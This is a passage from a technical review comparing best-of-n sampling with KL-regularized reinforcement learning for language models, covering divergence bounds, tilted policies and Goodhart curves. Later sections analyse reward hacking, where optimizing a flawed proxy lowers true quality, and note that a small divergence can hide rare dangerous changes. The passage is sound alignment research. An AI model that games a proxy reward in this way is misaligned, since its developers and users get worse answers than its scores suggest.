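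Mroueh's method also gives bounds for other measures of distance. Total variation is the largest difference between the two policies' probabilities for the same set of answers. Chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative change in probability over the base policy's answers. Forward KL reverses the roles of the two policies, so it is large when the new policy rarely gives answers that the base policy often gives.

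| n | KL | Total variation | Chi-squared | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General bound | ln n − (n − 1)/n | n^(−1/(n−1)) · (n − 1)/n | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | n − 1 − ln n |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 0.92 | 31 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.99 | 499 | 992 |

Going from 64 to 1,000 samples nearly doubles the KL divergence, multiplies the chi-squared divergence by 16 and hardly changes total variation. The same best-of-n experiment, with the same gold rewards, would therefore give a quite different Goodhart curve if another divergence were on the horizontal axis.

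Later theory treats the formula as an inequality, as in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) adds a bound for soft best-of-n:

KL ≤ ln[n / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−βR))],

where R is the largest possible reward and a larger β means stricter selection. With βR = 2 and n = 64 the bound is 1.90 nats, and it never exceeds 2 nats however many samples the developer draws. Softening the choice thus limits the divergence in a way that ordinary best-of-n can't.

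### Is KL divergence a fair common axis?

The best argument for plotting both methods against KL divergence is that KL divergence limits how much any optimizer can gain. Mroueh proves that if the base policy's proxy rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², no policy can raise the average proxy reward by more than √(2σ² KL). With σ = 1, the maximum gain is 2 points at a KL divergence of 2 nats and 4 points at 8 nats. In 2022, Bai and colleagues had guessed that the straight line they saw between reward and √KL might be such a limit.

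KL divergence limits the possible gain, but it doesn't measure how much an optimizer has gained or what else has changed, which is why Gao and colleagues warned against using it to compare methods. Suppose the base policy opens half its answers with "Sure" and half with "Certainly", and the reward model scores both equally. A policy that always says "Sure" is 0.69 nats from the base policy and no better or worse. Another policy that raises the chance of a dangerous answer from one in a million to one in a hundred is only 0.08 nats away, about an eighth as far, but its change matters far more. Beirami and colleagues treat a small divergence as a sign that the policy has kept the base policy's other abilities. That is reasonable on average, but a small divergence can't rule out rare and serious changes.

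The forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* gives a driving example with the same structure. A car has a safe policy of driving slowly near a cliff. Making a sharp right turn slightly more likely barely changes the distribution of its actions, but can send it over the edge. The post also describes an extreme case in which the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a large overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. A policy can then reach any average proxy reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

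Best-of-n multiplies each answer's probability by n·u^(n−1), which depends only on the answer's rank, so two answers with equal scores keep their relative probabilities. It can't make "Sure" more common unless the reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain it. PPO can also shift habits that earn no reward, because its updates come from a limited number of sampled answers and change weights that all answers share. Some of PPO's larger KL divergence may therefore come from these unrewarded shifts rather than stronger optimization, but these experiments didn't separate the two.

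The divergence also grows at different rates. In best-of-n it grows with ln n, and in unpenalized PPO it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, as one would expect if successive steps shift the probabilities in a similar direction. Doubling the number of PPO steps therefore roughly quadruples the divergence, for example from 2.5 to 10 nats, while best-of-n must go from 32 samples to 60,000 for the same increase.

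Two ways of selecting from the same base policy with the same proxy can reach the same win rate with different KL divergences. Beirami and colleagues compare best-of-n with "rewind-and-repeat", which draws answers until one passes a threshold score. To win 80% of comparisons with the base policy, rewind-and-repeat must accept the top 40% of answers. This takes 2.5 draws on average and produces a divergence of 0.92 nats. Best-of-4 has the same win rate with four draws and 0.64 nats. Which is more efficient depends on whether the developer wants to limit computation or KL divergence.

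OpenAI concluded that "not all nats are equal", meaning that the same amount of divergence from the base model can have different effects depending on the method. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier reported that, at the same average proxy reward, labelers rated best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good, though the PPO policy was further from the base policy. They didn't publish the data, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the extra divergence made the summaries neither better nor worse.

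Some recent theory replaces KL divergence with other measures. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses coverage, which measures how many times more likely a policy makes its answers than the base policy did. For best-of-n, this ratio is at most n, and its average over the returned answers is at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so the distance grows in proportion to the number of samples. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) bounds the losses of best-of-n with a related quantity, the E_M-divergence, which is the total probability a policy gives to answers beyond M times their base probability. These measures suit questions about how many samples selection needs. Like KL divergence, they also count changes unrelated to reward, so they don't solve the problem of the common axis.

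KL divergence remains useful for comparing runs of a single method, as the regular trends in the 2022 experiment show.

### Which way the published comparison would shift

Gao and colleagues used the formula to calculate the KL divergence of best-of-n, so their plots may overstate it but can't understate it. Any correction would move points on the best-of-n curve to the left without changing their height, so best-of-n would peak after even fewer nats. The PPO curve would stay where it is. The error therefore can't explain the finding that PPO uses much more KL than best-of-n, and correcting it would strengthen that finding. Beirami and colleagues likewise describe published curves of reward or win rate against KL as conservative for best-of-n.

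The size of the correction depends on the prompts, because the plotted value is an average over all of them. Suppose that for one prompt in five, the highest-scoring answer is short and has a base probability of 10%, and that the formula is exact for the rest. At n = 60,000, the true divergence is 2.3 nats for the first group and 10.0 for the rest, which averages 8.5. At n = 1,000, the average is 5.2 instead of 5.9. With these invented figures, the correction is far too small to change the comparison with PPO, but it would noticeably alter the coefficients α and β fitted to the best-of-n curve.

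Only the conversion from the number of samples to nats is in doubt. The team's successful forecast for n = 60,000 is unaffected, because the best-of-n law in effect relates gold reward to the number of samples.

Other comparisons are harder to correct because the figures for the trained policies also have problems. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) lists 3.17 nats for best-of-64, an upper bound for whole answers taken from the formula, beside divergences of fine-tuned models estimated from 2,000 sampled texts of 64 tokens each. In the ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues, the estimate for PPO was unreliable far from the base policy and could be several times too high. The best-of-n and PPO curves may therefore both lie too far to the right, and correcting them could either widen or narrow the gap.

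## Whether best-of-n and KL-regularized RL reach the same distribution

Several papers describe best-of-n as equivalent, or nearly equivalent, to KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The claim is about the tilted policy, which is the ideal solution of the reinforcement learning objective, not the policy a PPO run produces. Best-of-n and the tilted policy both make high-scoring answers more likely, but best-of-n weights answers by rank and the tilted policy weights them by score. How much this difference matters depends on how the scores are distributed, how many samples the developer draws and what counts as success.

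### Why the tilted policy is the only optimum

For a single prompt, KL-regularized RL maximizes

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The proof uses the same first step as DPO, which solves the tilted policy's formula for the reward:

r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z.

Putting this expression for r into the objective makes the base policy cancel:

J(π) = β ln Z + β Σ π(y) [ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) − ln(π(y)/π₀(y))]
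= β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the tilted policy π* is the unique optimum, with value β ln Z.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives this proof for a finite set of outputs. The proof also shows that any other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from the tilted policy. In the career example with β = 0.5, the tilted policy scores 0.675 on the objective and the base policy scores 0.32. Best-of-n comes closest to the optimum at n = 5, where it scores 0.617, but doesn't reach it for any n.

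A language model may not be able to represent the tilted policy exactly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, by the same identity, the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

### The tilted policy as a Bayesian update

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the tilted policy as a Bayesian posterior, with the base policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence.

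Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β = 1. The base policy writes text A 60% of the time and text B 40% of the time. A has a 50% chance of being inoffensive, and B is certain to be. Multiplying each text's prior probability by its chance of being inoffensive gives 0.30 for A and 0.40 for B, so the posterior is 43% for A and 57% for B. With β = 0.5, the chance of being inoffensive is squared before multiplying, and the posterior becomes 27% for A and 73% for B.

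On this reading, the KL penalty changes the optimum as well as restraining training. Without it, the optimal model writes only the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, reinforcement learning becomes variational inference, a standard way of approximating a posterior by adjusting the parameters of a simpler model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole sequence of states.

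Best-of-n also fits this scheme, but it updates the base policy on different evidence, namely that an answer outscored n − 1 fresh answers. The probability of this is u^(n−1), where u is the answer's rank quantile.

Korbak and colleagues distinguish choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Best-of-n and KL-regularized RL generally have different targets, so even perfect training would not make their output distributions match.

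### Best-of-n as a tilt of the log-quantile

Each method multiplies an answer's base probability by a factor that never falls as the proxy reward rises:

- best-of-n: n·u^(n−1)
- tilted policy: exp(r/β)/Z

If rewards are continuous and have no ties, the best-of-n factor equals n·exp((n − 1) ln u), where u is the answer's quantile. The tilted policy's factor has the same form, with ln u as the reward and 1/(n − 1) as β. Best-of-n is therefore the exact optimum of KL-regularized RL with that reward and β.

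The log-quantile reward is −4.6 for an answer at the 1st percentile, −0.69 at the median and −0.01 at the 99th percentile, and it is never above zero. It therefore separates bad answers from mediocre ones sharply but hardly separates good answers from excellent ones, whereas a raw score may do the opposite.

The two methods agree exactly if the raw score already has this shape, which means that

r = b + β(n − 1) ln u

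for some maximum score b. The shortfall b − r then follows an exponential distribution with mean β(n − 1). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves that, when scores never tie, no other reward distribution gives an exact match. One distribution of this shape does serve for every n, with a different β each time. If the mean shortfall is 1, best-of-2 matches β = 1 and best-of-11 matches β = 0.1.

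The two methods still reach nearly the same distribution when the outputs are discrete but numerous. The same paper replaces the continuous outputs with d equally likely ones and keeps the log-quantile reward. For n = 10, the divergence between the two methods is then about 0.16/d², or 0.000016 nats with 100 outputs.

Pass/fail rewards are an exception because many answers receive the same reward. With only two reward levels, both methods can only raise the share of passing answers, so on any one prompt best-of-n matches a tilted policy with some β. On a prompt where 10% of the base policy's answers pass, best-of-4 returns a passing answer 34% of the time, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. A tilted policy with β = 0.64 does the same. On a prompt where 50% pass, best-of-4 reaches 94% and multiplies the odds by 15. The matching β is then 0.37, so no single β matches best-of-4 on both prompts.

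Both methods also leave the relative probabilities of the passing answers unchanged, if best-of-n breaks ties at random. Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty can change them, since any policy that always passes is optimal, including one that repeats a single passing answer.

### Normally distributed rewards

Suppose the base policy's proxy reward, measured in standard deviations from its mean, is normally distributed. Tilting this distribution shifts its mean by 1/β and leaves its spread unchanged, so the KL divergence is half the square of the shift.

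At n = 1,000, best-of-n has a divergence of 5.91 nats, and its answers score an average of 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The tilted policy with the same divergence averages √(2 × 5.91) = 3.44, the highest any policy can achieve at that divergence. Best-of-n needs about 2,000 samples to match that average, which raises its divergence to 6.6 nats.

The average rewards are close, but the factors behind them are not:

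| Answer's proxy reward | Factor under best-of-1,000 | Factor under the tilted policy |
|---|---|---|
| average | practically 0 | 0.003 |
| +2 standard deviations | 0.0000001 | 2.6 |
| +3 | 260 | 82 |
| +4 | 970 | 2,500 |
| +5 | 1,000 | 79,000 |

In the last two rows, the factor for best-of-n is at or near its limit of n, while the tilted policy's factor keeps growing. The tilted policy's rewards also vary more, with a standard deviation of 1, compared with about 0.35 for best-of-1,000. The tilted policy returns middling answers, with rewards below +2, in 7.5% of cases, which practically never happens with best-of-1,000. Its reward exceeds +4 in 29% of cases, compared with 3% for best-of-1,000.

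*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n, under what the paper calls strong assumptions, by a tilted policy with β of roughly σ/√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This choice of β can bring the two average rewards close together. When rewards are normally distributed, though, the tilted policy can't reproduce best-of-n's narrower spread, because tilting doesn't change the spread.

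The proof above also gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the tilted policy. When both have the same KL from the base policy, their objectives differ only in average reward, so the divergence is best-of-n's reward shortfall divided by β. For n = 1,000, the shortfall is 0.196 and 1/β is 3.44, so the divergence is 0.67 nats.

| n | KL from base policy (nats) | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, tilted policy | KL of best-of-n from tilted policy (nats) |
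|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 0.67 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 0.90 |

Best-of-n always achieves more than 90% of the possible gain in these rows. As n grows, this share rises, but the two distributions move further apart. The methods could therefore look almost interchangeable on a plot of proxy reward against KL divergence while returning noticeably different answers.

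### Long outputs and exponentially many samples

In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) try to explain why best-of-n often matches or beats more elaborate methods on plots of reward against KL divergence. No policy can get a higher expected reward than the tilted policy at the same KL divergence, so a trained policy that does worse than best-of-n on such a plot has not reached that optimum.

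Their main result is that best-of-n and the tilted policy become equivalent as outputs grow longer. They simplify by assuming that the language model draws every token independently from the same distribution and that an answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. The number of samples must also grow exponentially with length, as n = exp(mδ) for an answer of m tokens, where δ is the KL divergence allowed per token.

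Under these conditions, an answer's reward depends only on how often each token occurs in it. Both methods then favor answers with nearly the same mix of tokens. In one example with three possible tokens, ten-token answers and δ = 0.11, n is about 3, and the average token mix under best-of-n is already very close to the tilted policy's. Yang and colleagues show that the expected rewards converge, then use the relation between reward shortfall and divergence to conclude that the distributions are close.

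As answers get longer, the number of samples needed soon becomes impossible to generate. At δ = 0.11, a 100-token answer needs about 60,000 samples and a 500-token answer needs about 8 × 10²³. If a developer instead keeps n fixed, the divergence per token shrinks towards zero as answers get longer, and the theorem no longer applies.

Real language models don't choose tokens independently. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* extends the result to Markov models, in which each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. The reward must still be a sum of terms that each depend on a short stretch of text. Penalties for repeated phrases can have this form, but a reward model that scores the correctness of a whole argument generally does not.

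The 2026 theorem also establishes only that the divergence between the two methods, divided by the length of the answer, goes to zero, but the total divergence may not go to zero. The table for normal rewards shows how this can happen. The divergence between the methods rises from 0.11 nats at n = 4 to 0.90 nats at n = 60,000, but falls from 17% to 9% as a share of the distance from the base policy. The theorem establishes that the methods agree on the average reward per token, but not that they return the same answers with similar probabilities.

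### Near-optimal win rates

A different equivalence holds at ordinary values of n when RL maximizes win rate against the base policy instead of expected proxy reward. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, asked which policy has the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. An answer at rank quantile u beats a fraction u of the base policy's answers, so the win rate is the average of u. Maximizing it with a KL penalty is KL-regularized RL with u as the reward, and the optimal policy multiplies each base probability by a factor proportional to exp(cu), where c sets the strength of optimization.

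Best-of-n gives the same distribution as KL-regularized RL with ln u as the reward, where u is the fraction of the base policy's answers that the proxy scores lower. Using u itself as the reward gives the highest win rate against the base policy for a given KL divergence. The two rewards have almost the same slope near u = 1, where most of the selected answers lie, so best-of-n comes very close to this optimum. The difference is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the optimal policy wins 67.6% with the same divergence from the base policy. Even there, the divergence between the two policies is about 0.02 nats. At n = 4, the win rates are 80.0% and 80.4%.

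Gui and colleagues describe best-of-n as essentially equivalent to the policy that reinforcement learning produces after a particular monotone transformation of the reward. The claim depends on this transformation, because ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the untransformed reward.

Gui and colleagues argue for using the win rate because comparisons reveal only which answer is better, so any increasing transformation of the reward would fit the data equally well. This is right if one trusts only the order of the answers, but if the Bradley–Terry model is accurate, the size of a score difference also has meaning. They concede that win rate is the wrong goal when rewards have an absolute scale, because it counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

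Developers can also train a model to imitate best-of-n, which avoids drawing n answers at every use. Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, learns from the best and worst of eight sampled answers. In tests on dialogue and summarization with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, it reached high win rates with little change in answer length, while DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average length when tuned to win about as often. The experiments did not include PPO, so they don't show how BoNBoN compares with KL-regularized RL. *BOND* also trains a policy towards the best-of-n distribution and describes its method as a reinforcement learning algorithm. Training and best-of-n selection can thus target the same distribution if the developer chooses it.

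### A counterexample with three outputs

The equivalence can fail badly when rewards are unevenly spaced. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) plots a case with three possible outputs, with base probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. The rarest output has a much higher reward than the other two, whose rewards are close together.

The table works out this case for best-of-4, alongside the tilted policy with the same KL divergence of 0.42 nats:

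| | Worst output | Middle output | Best output | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 75% | 20% | 5% | 0.086 |
| Best-of-4 | 32% | 50% | 19% | 0.239 |
| Tilted policy | 47% | 19% | 34% | 0.318 |

Much of best-of-4's divergence comes from moving probability from the worst output to the middle one, which hardly raises the reward. The tilted policy leaves the middle output's probability almost unchanged and concentrates probability on the best output. Best-of-4 achieves about two thirds of the tilted policy's gain in reward.

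In the paper's plot, best-of-n stays clearly below the best possible trade-off until n is about 50. By then it returns the best output 92% of the time, so the two methods can no longer differ much. The example rules out any general guarantee that best-of-n with a fixed n approximates the tilted policy.

### Samplers that approximate the tilted policy

Sampling from the tilted policy directly, without any training, is difficult because a language model writes one token at a time, while the reward applies to the finished answer. As Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, computing the next token's correct probability would require summing over every possible continuation, taking into account each one's probability and reward.

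Adjusting each token separately does not solve this. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) studies the case where the reward is the model's own log-probability for the answer. The tilted policy then raises each answer's original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose two opening words are equally likely, and the first has one possible continuation while the second has ten equally likely ones. With β = 1, the tilted policy picks the first word 91% of the time. Applying the same power to the next-word probabilities leaves each opening word at 50%, because it ignores the continuations.

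Soft best-of-n avoids the problem by working with finished answers. It draws n answers from the base policy and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(r/λ). A very small λ gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives the base policy. For a fixed λ, the method converges to the tilted policy with β = λ as n grows. Both use the same weights, so the only error comes from estimating the normalizing constant from n samples instead of all possible answers.

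*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n and that no faster rate holds in general. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence of the tilted policy from soft best-of-n is at most

sinh²(1/(2λ))/n.

This bound requires 28 samples to guarantee a divergence below 0.05 nats at λ = 0.5, but about 110,000 at λ = 0.1. Strong tilts put most of their weight on answers that a small sample probably doesn't contain. Soft best-of-n can therefore approximate mild KL-regularized RL with few samples, but may need a great many to approximate an aggressive version.

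Best-of-Poisson, which Khalaf and colleagues propose, randomizes the number of samples instead of the choice among them. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs ordinary best-of-n with that many answers. Averaging n·u^(n−1) over the random n gives the factor

(μu + 1) exp(μ(u − 1)).

The exponential in u makes best-of-Poisson close to a tilted policy whose reward is u. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that, when both have the same average reward, best-of-Poisson diverges from the base policy by at most 0.007 nats more than the tilted policy does.

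That figure assumes proxy rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Khalaf and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because one can convert any continuous reward into its quantile. The conversion keeps the answers in the same order but changes the tilted policy. Best-of-Poisson, like best-of-n, depends only on how the answers rank, and it can't multiply an answer's probability by more than μ + 1. It approximates the policy with the best win rate. The paper calls it an approximation to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is accurate only when the raw scores are close to evenly spread.

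### How the divergence is shared among prompts

The comparison so far has covered one prompt at a time. Across many prompts, the two methods reach different distributions even if every prompt's rewards have the log-quantile shape.

Beirami and colleagues proved a bound on best-of-n's divergence that is the same for every prompt, and with continuous rewards best-of-n reaches that bound on every prompt. Reinforcement learning normally maximizes an average over prompts with a single β, as in the objective Tomihari and Sato write out. The optimum on each prompt is the tilted policy with that β, and its divergence depends on how much the rewards vary on that prompt.

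Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, show that as the tilt strength t = 1/β increases, the divergence grows at a rate of exactly t times the variance of the reward under the current tilted policy. For slight tilts, the divergence is about σ²/(2β²) and the gain in proxy reward is about σ²/β, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy. Both formulas are exact when the reward is normally distributed. The gain is then proportional to the square root of the divergence, a pattern that Korbak and colleagues had said their Bayesian account did not yet explain.

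Take two prompts with normal rewards, one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the other of 2, and compare the tilted policy at β = 1 with best-of-7, which has nearly the same average divergence:

| | Narrow rewards (σ = 0.5) | Wide rewards (σ = 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, tilted policy (nats) | 0.13 | 2.00 | 1.06 |
| KL, best-of-7 (nats) | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Gain, tilted policy | 0.25 | 4.00 | 2.13 |
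| Gain, best-of-7 | 0.68 | 2.70 | 1.69 |

The tilted policy's divergence is 16 times as large on the second prompt as on the first. Most of its advantage in average proxy reward comes from this difference. If its divergence were 1.06 nats on each prompt, its average gain would be 1.82.

Adding a constant to all the scores on one prompt affects neither method. Doubling the scores on one prompt leaves best-of-n unchanged but has the same effect on the optimal KL-regularized policy as halving β for that prompt. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, wider gaps between scores mean the model predicts stronger preferences. KL-regularized RL therefore optimizes hardest on the prompts where the reward model predicts the strongest preferences, whether or not those predictions are correct.

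Choi and colleagues mostly tilt a whole pool of items at once, which can also shift weight from one prompt to another. Best-of-n and trained models can't do that because users choose the prompts.

In general, best-of-n and KL-regularized RL do not have the same target distribution. The distributions match exactly on a single prompt if the reward is pass/fail or has the log-quantile shape, and on every prompt if the developer trains on the log-quantile with β = 1/(n − 1). They nearly match if the goal is to win comparisons with the base policy. For long answers, they match per token, but only under strong assumptions and with an impractically large number of samples. With an ordinary reward model, a fixed n and one β for all prompts, the two methods can reach similar average proxy rewards, but they produce different answers and differ in how strongly they optimize on each prompt.

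## What theory predicts for true quality as selection gets harder

Gold reward depends on how large the proxy's errors can get and whether they are related to answer quality. The results in this section assume that best-of-n can draw any number of samples and that KL-regularized reinforcement learning reaches the tilted policy exactly.

### Independent normal noise

Suppose the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the gold reward and X is an error independent of it. Both are normally distributed with mean zero, and their variances are σ_V² and σ_X². The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward u is then

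E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²).

Best-of-n and the tilted policy both choose answers by proxy reward alone, so the average gain in gold reward is this same fraction of the average gain in proxy reward.

If both variances are 1, the fraction is one half and the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1.41. Best-of-1,000 picks answers averaging 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so it gains 4.58 points of proxy reward and 2.29 of gold reward. The tilted policy with the same KL divergence gains 4.86 points of proxy reward and 2.43 of gold reward.

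If the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of quality, the gap between proxy and gold reward widens as selection gets harder, but gold reward never falls. Gold reward can fall only if at least one of these assumptions is false.

### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues derive a limit on the gain from the amount of preference data, which their experiments then tested. In their model, every possible answer has an independent gold reward drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. The preference data consist of M pairwise comparisons, made without knowing which prompt will come. The base policy knows nothing about the rewards, and the optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way it likes, as long as its expected KL divergence from the base policy is at most K nats.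 Its average gain in gold reward is then at most

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

The first of the proof's two bounds on the gain comes from the divergence. A standard inequality from information theory limits the gain to at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t, and minimizing over t gives a bound of σ√(2K).

The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others, so choosing an answer that was not compared gains nothing on average. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are admissible, and the best of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula covers the option of choosing an answer with no expected gain.

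For example, if M is 300,000 and p is 0.001, then ln(1 + 2pM) is 6.4 and the gain can't exceed 3.6σ. The divergence sets the tighter limit until it reaches 6.4 nats, which takes best-of-n about 1,600 samples. Beyond that, only more comparisons can raise the limit.

A policy can achieve a gain of the same order as the upper bound if the developer takes about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, which gives their complete ranking. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the divergence budget should grow at the same rate as ln(pM).

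The bound levels off but doesn't fall. In the construction that nearly attains it, the proxy reward of each answer is its expected gold reward given the comparisons. With such a proxy, every policy's average gold reward equals its average proxy reward, so stronger optimization can't lower average gold reward. In this model, gold reward can fall only if the proxy gives its top-scoring answers higher rewards than the comparisons justify.

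The assumption of independent rewards is also unrealistic, because real answers resemble one another and a reward model generalizes from compared answers to new ones. The theoretical model represents all such generalization by the single number p.

### Four possible curves

Khalaf and colleagues ask what shape a Goodhart curve can have. Let g(u) be the average gold reward of answers at rank quantile u. The gold reward of best-of-n is then

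f(n) = ∫ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du, for u from 0 to 1.

Their theorem states that gold reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. It has three conditions:

- For any two ranks, stronger optimization strictly increases the probability of the higher one relative to the lower one.
- The rate at which the logarithm of an answer's probability changes with the optimization parameter is continuous in rank and strictly increasing.
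- Gold reward is bounded and never negative. Adding a constant makes any bounded reward meet the second part.

Best-of-n meets the first two conditions, and so do best-of-Poisson and the tilted policy. The slopes of g at the two ends then determine the shape:

| Shape of the gold-reward curve | Slope of g at the lowest ranks | Slope of g at the highest ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | zero or positive | zero or positive |
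| Reward hacking: rises, then falls | positive | negative |
| "Reward grokking": falls, then rises | negative | positive |
| Immediate decline | zero or negative | zero or negative |

The theorem is too general as stated. Suppose the gold reward g(u) is 1 when the proxy rank u is between 0.1 and 0.2 or between 0.9 and 0.95, and 0 elsewhere. This function meets every condition of the theorem, but the expected gold reward under best-of-n is 0.15 at n = 1, 0.12 at n = 2, 0.26 at n = 14 and 0.07 at n = 50, so the curve changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if g changes direction at most once, because averaging g with the weights n·u^(n−1) can't add changes of direction.

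The condition on the lowest ranks describes the curve as n approaches zero, but real selection starts at n = 1. If gold reward peaks at rank 0.2 and falls from there, then by the table the curve should rise and then fall. The whole rise lies below n = 1, however, so any real selection lowers gold reward. A more practical test is whether gold reward correlates positively with proxy rank, because best-of-2 beats a single answer exactly when it does.

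Reward hacking, which Khalaf and colleagues call inevitable, occurs only if the very highest-scoring answers are worse on average than those just below them. This can happen even with an almost perfect proxy. Suppose an answer's gold reward equals u, the fraction of answers the proxy scores lower, except that the top 1 in 10,000 answers have a gold reward of 0. Average gold reward rises from 0.50 for a single answer to 0.98 at n = 100, then falls to 0.90 at n = 1,000 and 0.37 at n = 10,000. If a share ε of answers is faulty in this way, the peak lies near n = 1/√ε, long before a typical batch contains a faulty answer. Beyond the peak, extra samples add so little that even a slight risk of selecting a faulty answer outweighs the gain.

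For the tilted policy, gold reward rises with 1/β as long as gold and proxy reward have a positive covariance under the current policy, and it peaks when that covariance reaches zero.

HedgeTune, an algorithm in the same paper, looks for the peak using a sample of answers with both proxy and gold scores. It needs gold scores only once, for calibration. If the curve has several turning points, it might pick the wrong one. The team tested it on 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with a proxy that equaled the gold reward except among its top-scoring answers, where the relation was reversed. With the top 5% reversed, soft best-of-n at its best setting earned about 10% more gold reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onward.

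### Coverage and the worst case at large n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* assumes only that the proxy is accurate on typical answers. Let ε be the proxy's root-mean-square error on answers from the base policy, and R the largest possible reward. The paper compares best-of-n with any better policy. C is that policy's coverage, which measures how many times more likely its answers are under it than under the base policy, averaged over those answers. If the base policy is correct 10% of the time, and the better policy is always correct but otherwise the same, C is 10.

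Up to a constant factor, and once n is large enough relative to C, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

R·C·ln(R/ε)/n + ε√n.

The first term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to include a good answer. The second is the loss from the proxy's errors. Best-of-n makes any answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, so it can raise the mean squared error by at most a factor of n, and the root mean squared error by at most √n. With ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this second term is 0.1 at n = 100. At n = 10,000 it is 1, and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

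The growth with √n does occur in the worst case. Suppose the base policy nearly always gives answers worth 0.8, which the proxy scores correctly, but once in 2,500 draws gives an answer worth 0.4 that the proxy scores at 0.9. The proxy's root-mean-square error is only 0.01, yet best-of-2,500 returns the bad answer 63% of the time, which lowers the average gold reward from 0.80 to 0.55. The paper proves that such cases exist for every n, but it does not predict a decline for every reward model.

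Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. Cutting the error ε to an eighth would therefore cut the shortfall to about a quarter with best-of-n, but to about an eighth with the best possible method. With pass/fail rewards, however, best-of-n comes close to the best possible rate if n is chosen well.

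The paper's own method, InferenceTimePessimism, weights answers in proportion to how far their score exceeds a threshold, whereas the tilted policy's weights grow exponentially with the score. InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows. According to the paper, the tilted policy can fail to achieve this guarantee for every choice of β.

In tests on school arithmetic with 8,192 samples and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base policy, while the new method raised it by 0.9%. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n raised it by 13.1% and the new method raised it by 12.4%, so the new method's extra caution helped mainly when the proxy was poor.

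Whether best-of-n is optimal also depends on how success is measured. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* measures success by the win rate under the gold reward, and the proxy's error by how often it misorders two answers from the base policy. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal, and InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse than a method designed for the win rate. Best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large. A low rate of misordered pairs does not guarantee a high average gold reward, because the answers in those pairs may differ enormously in quality.

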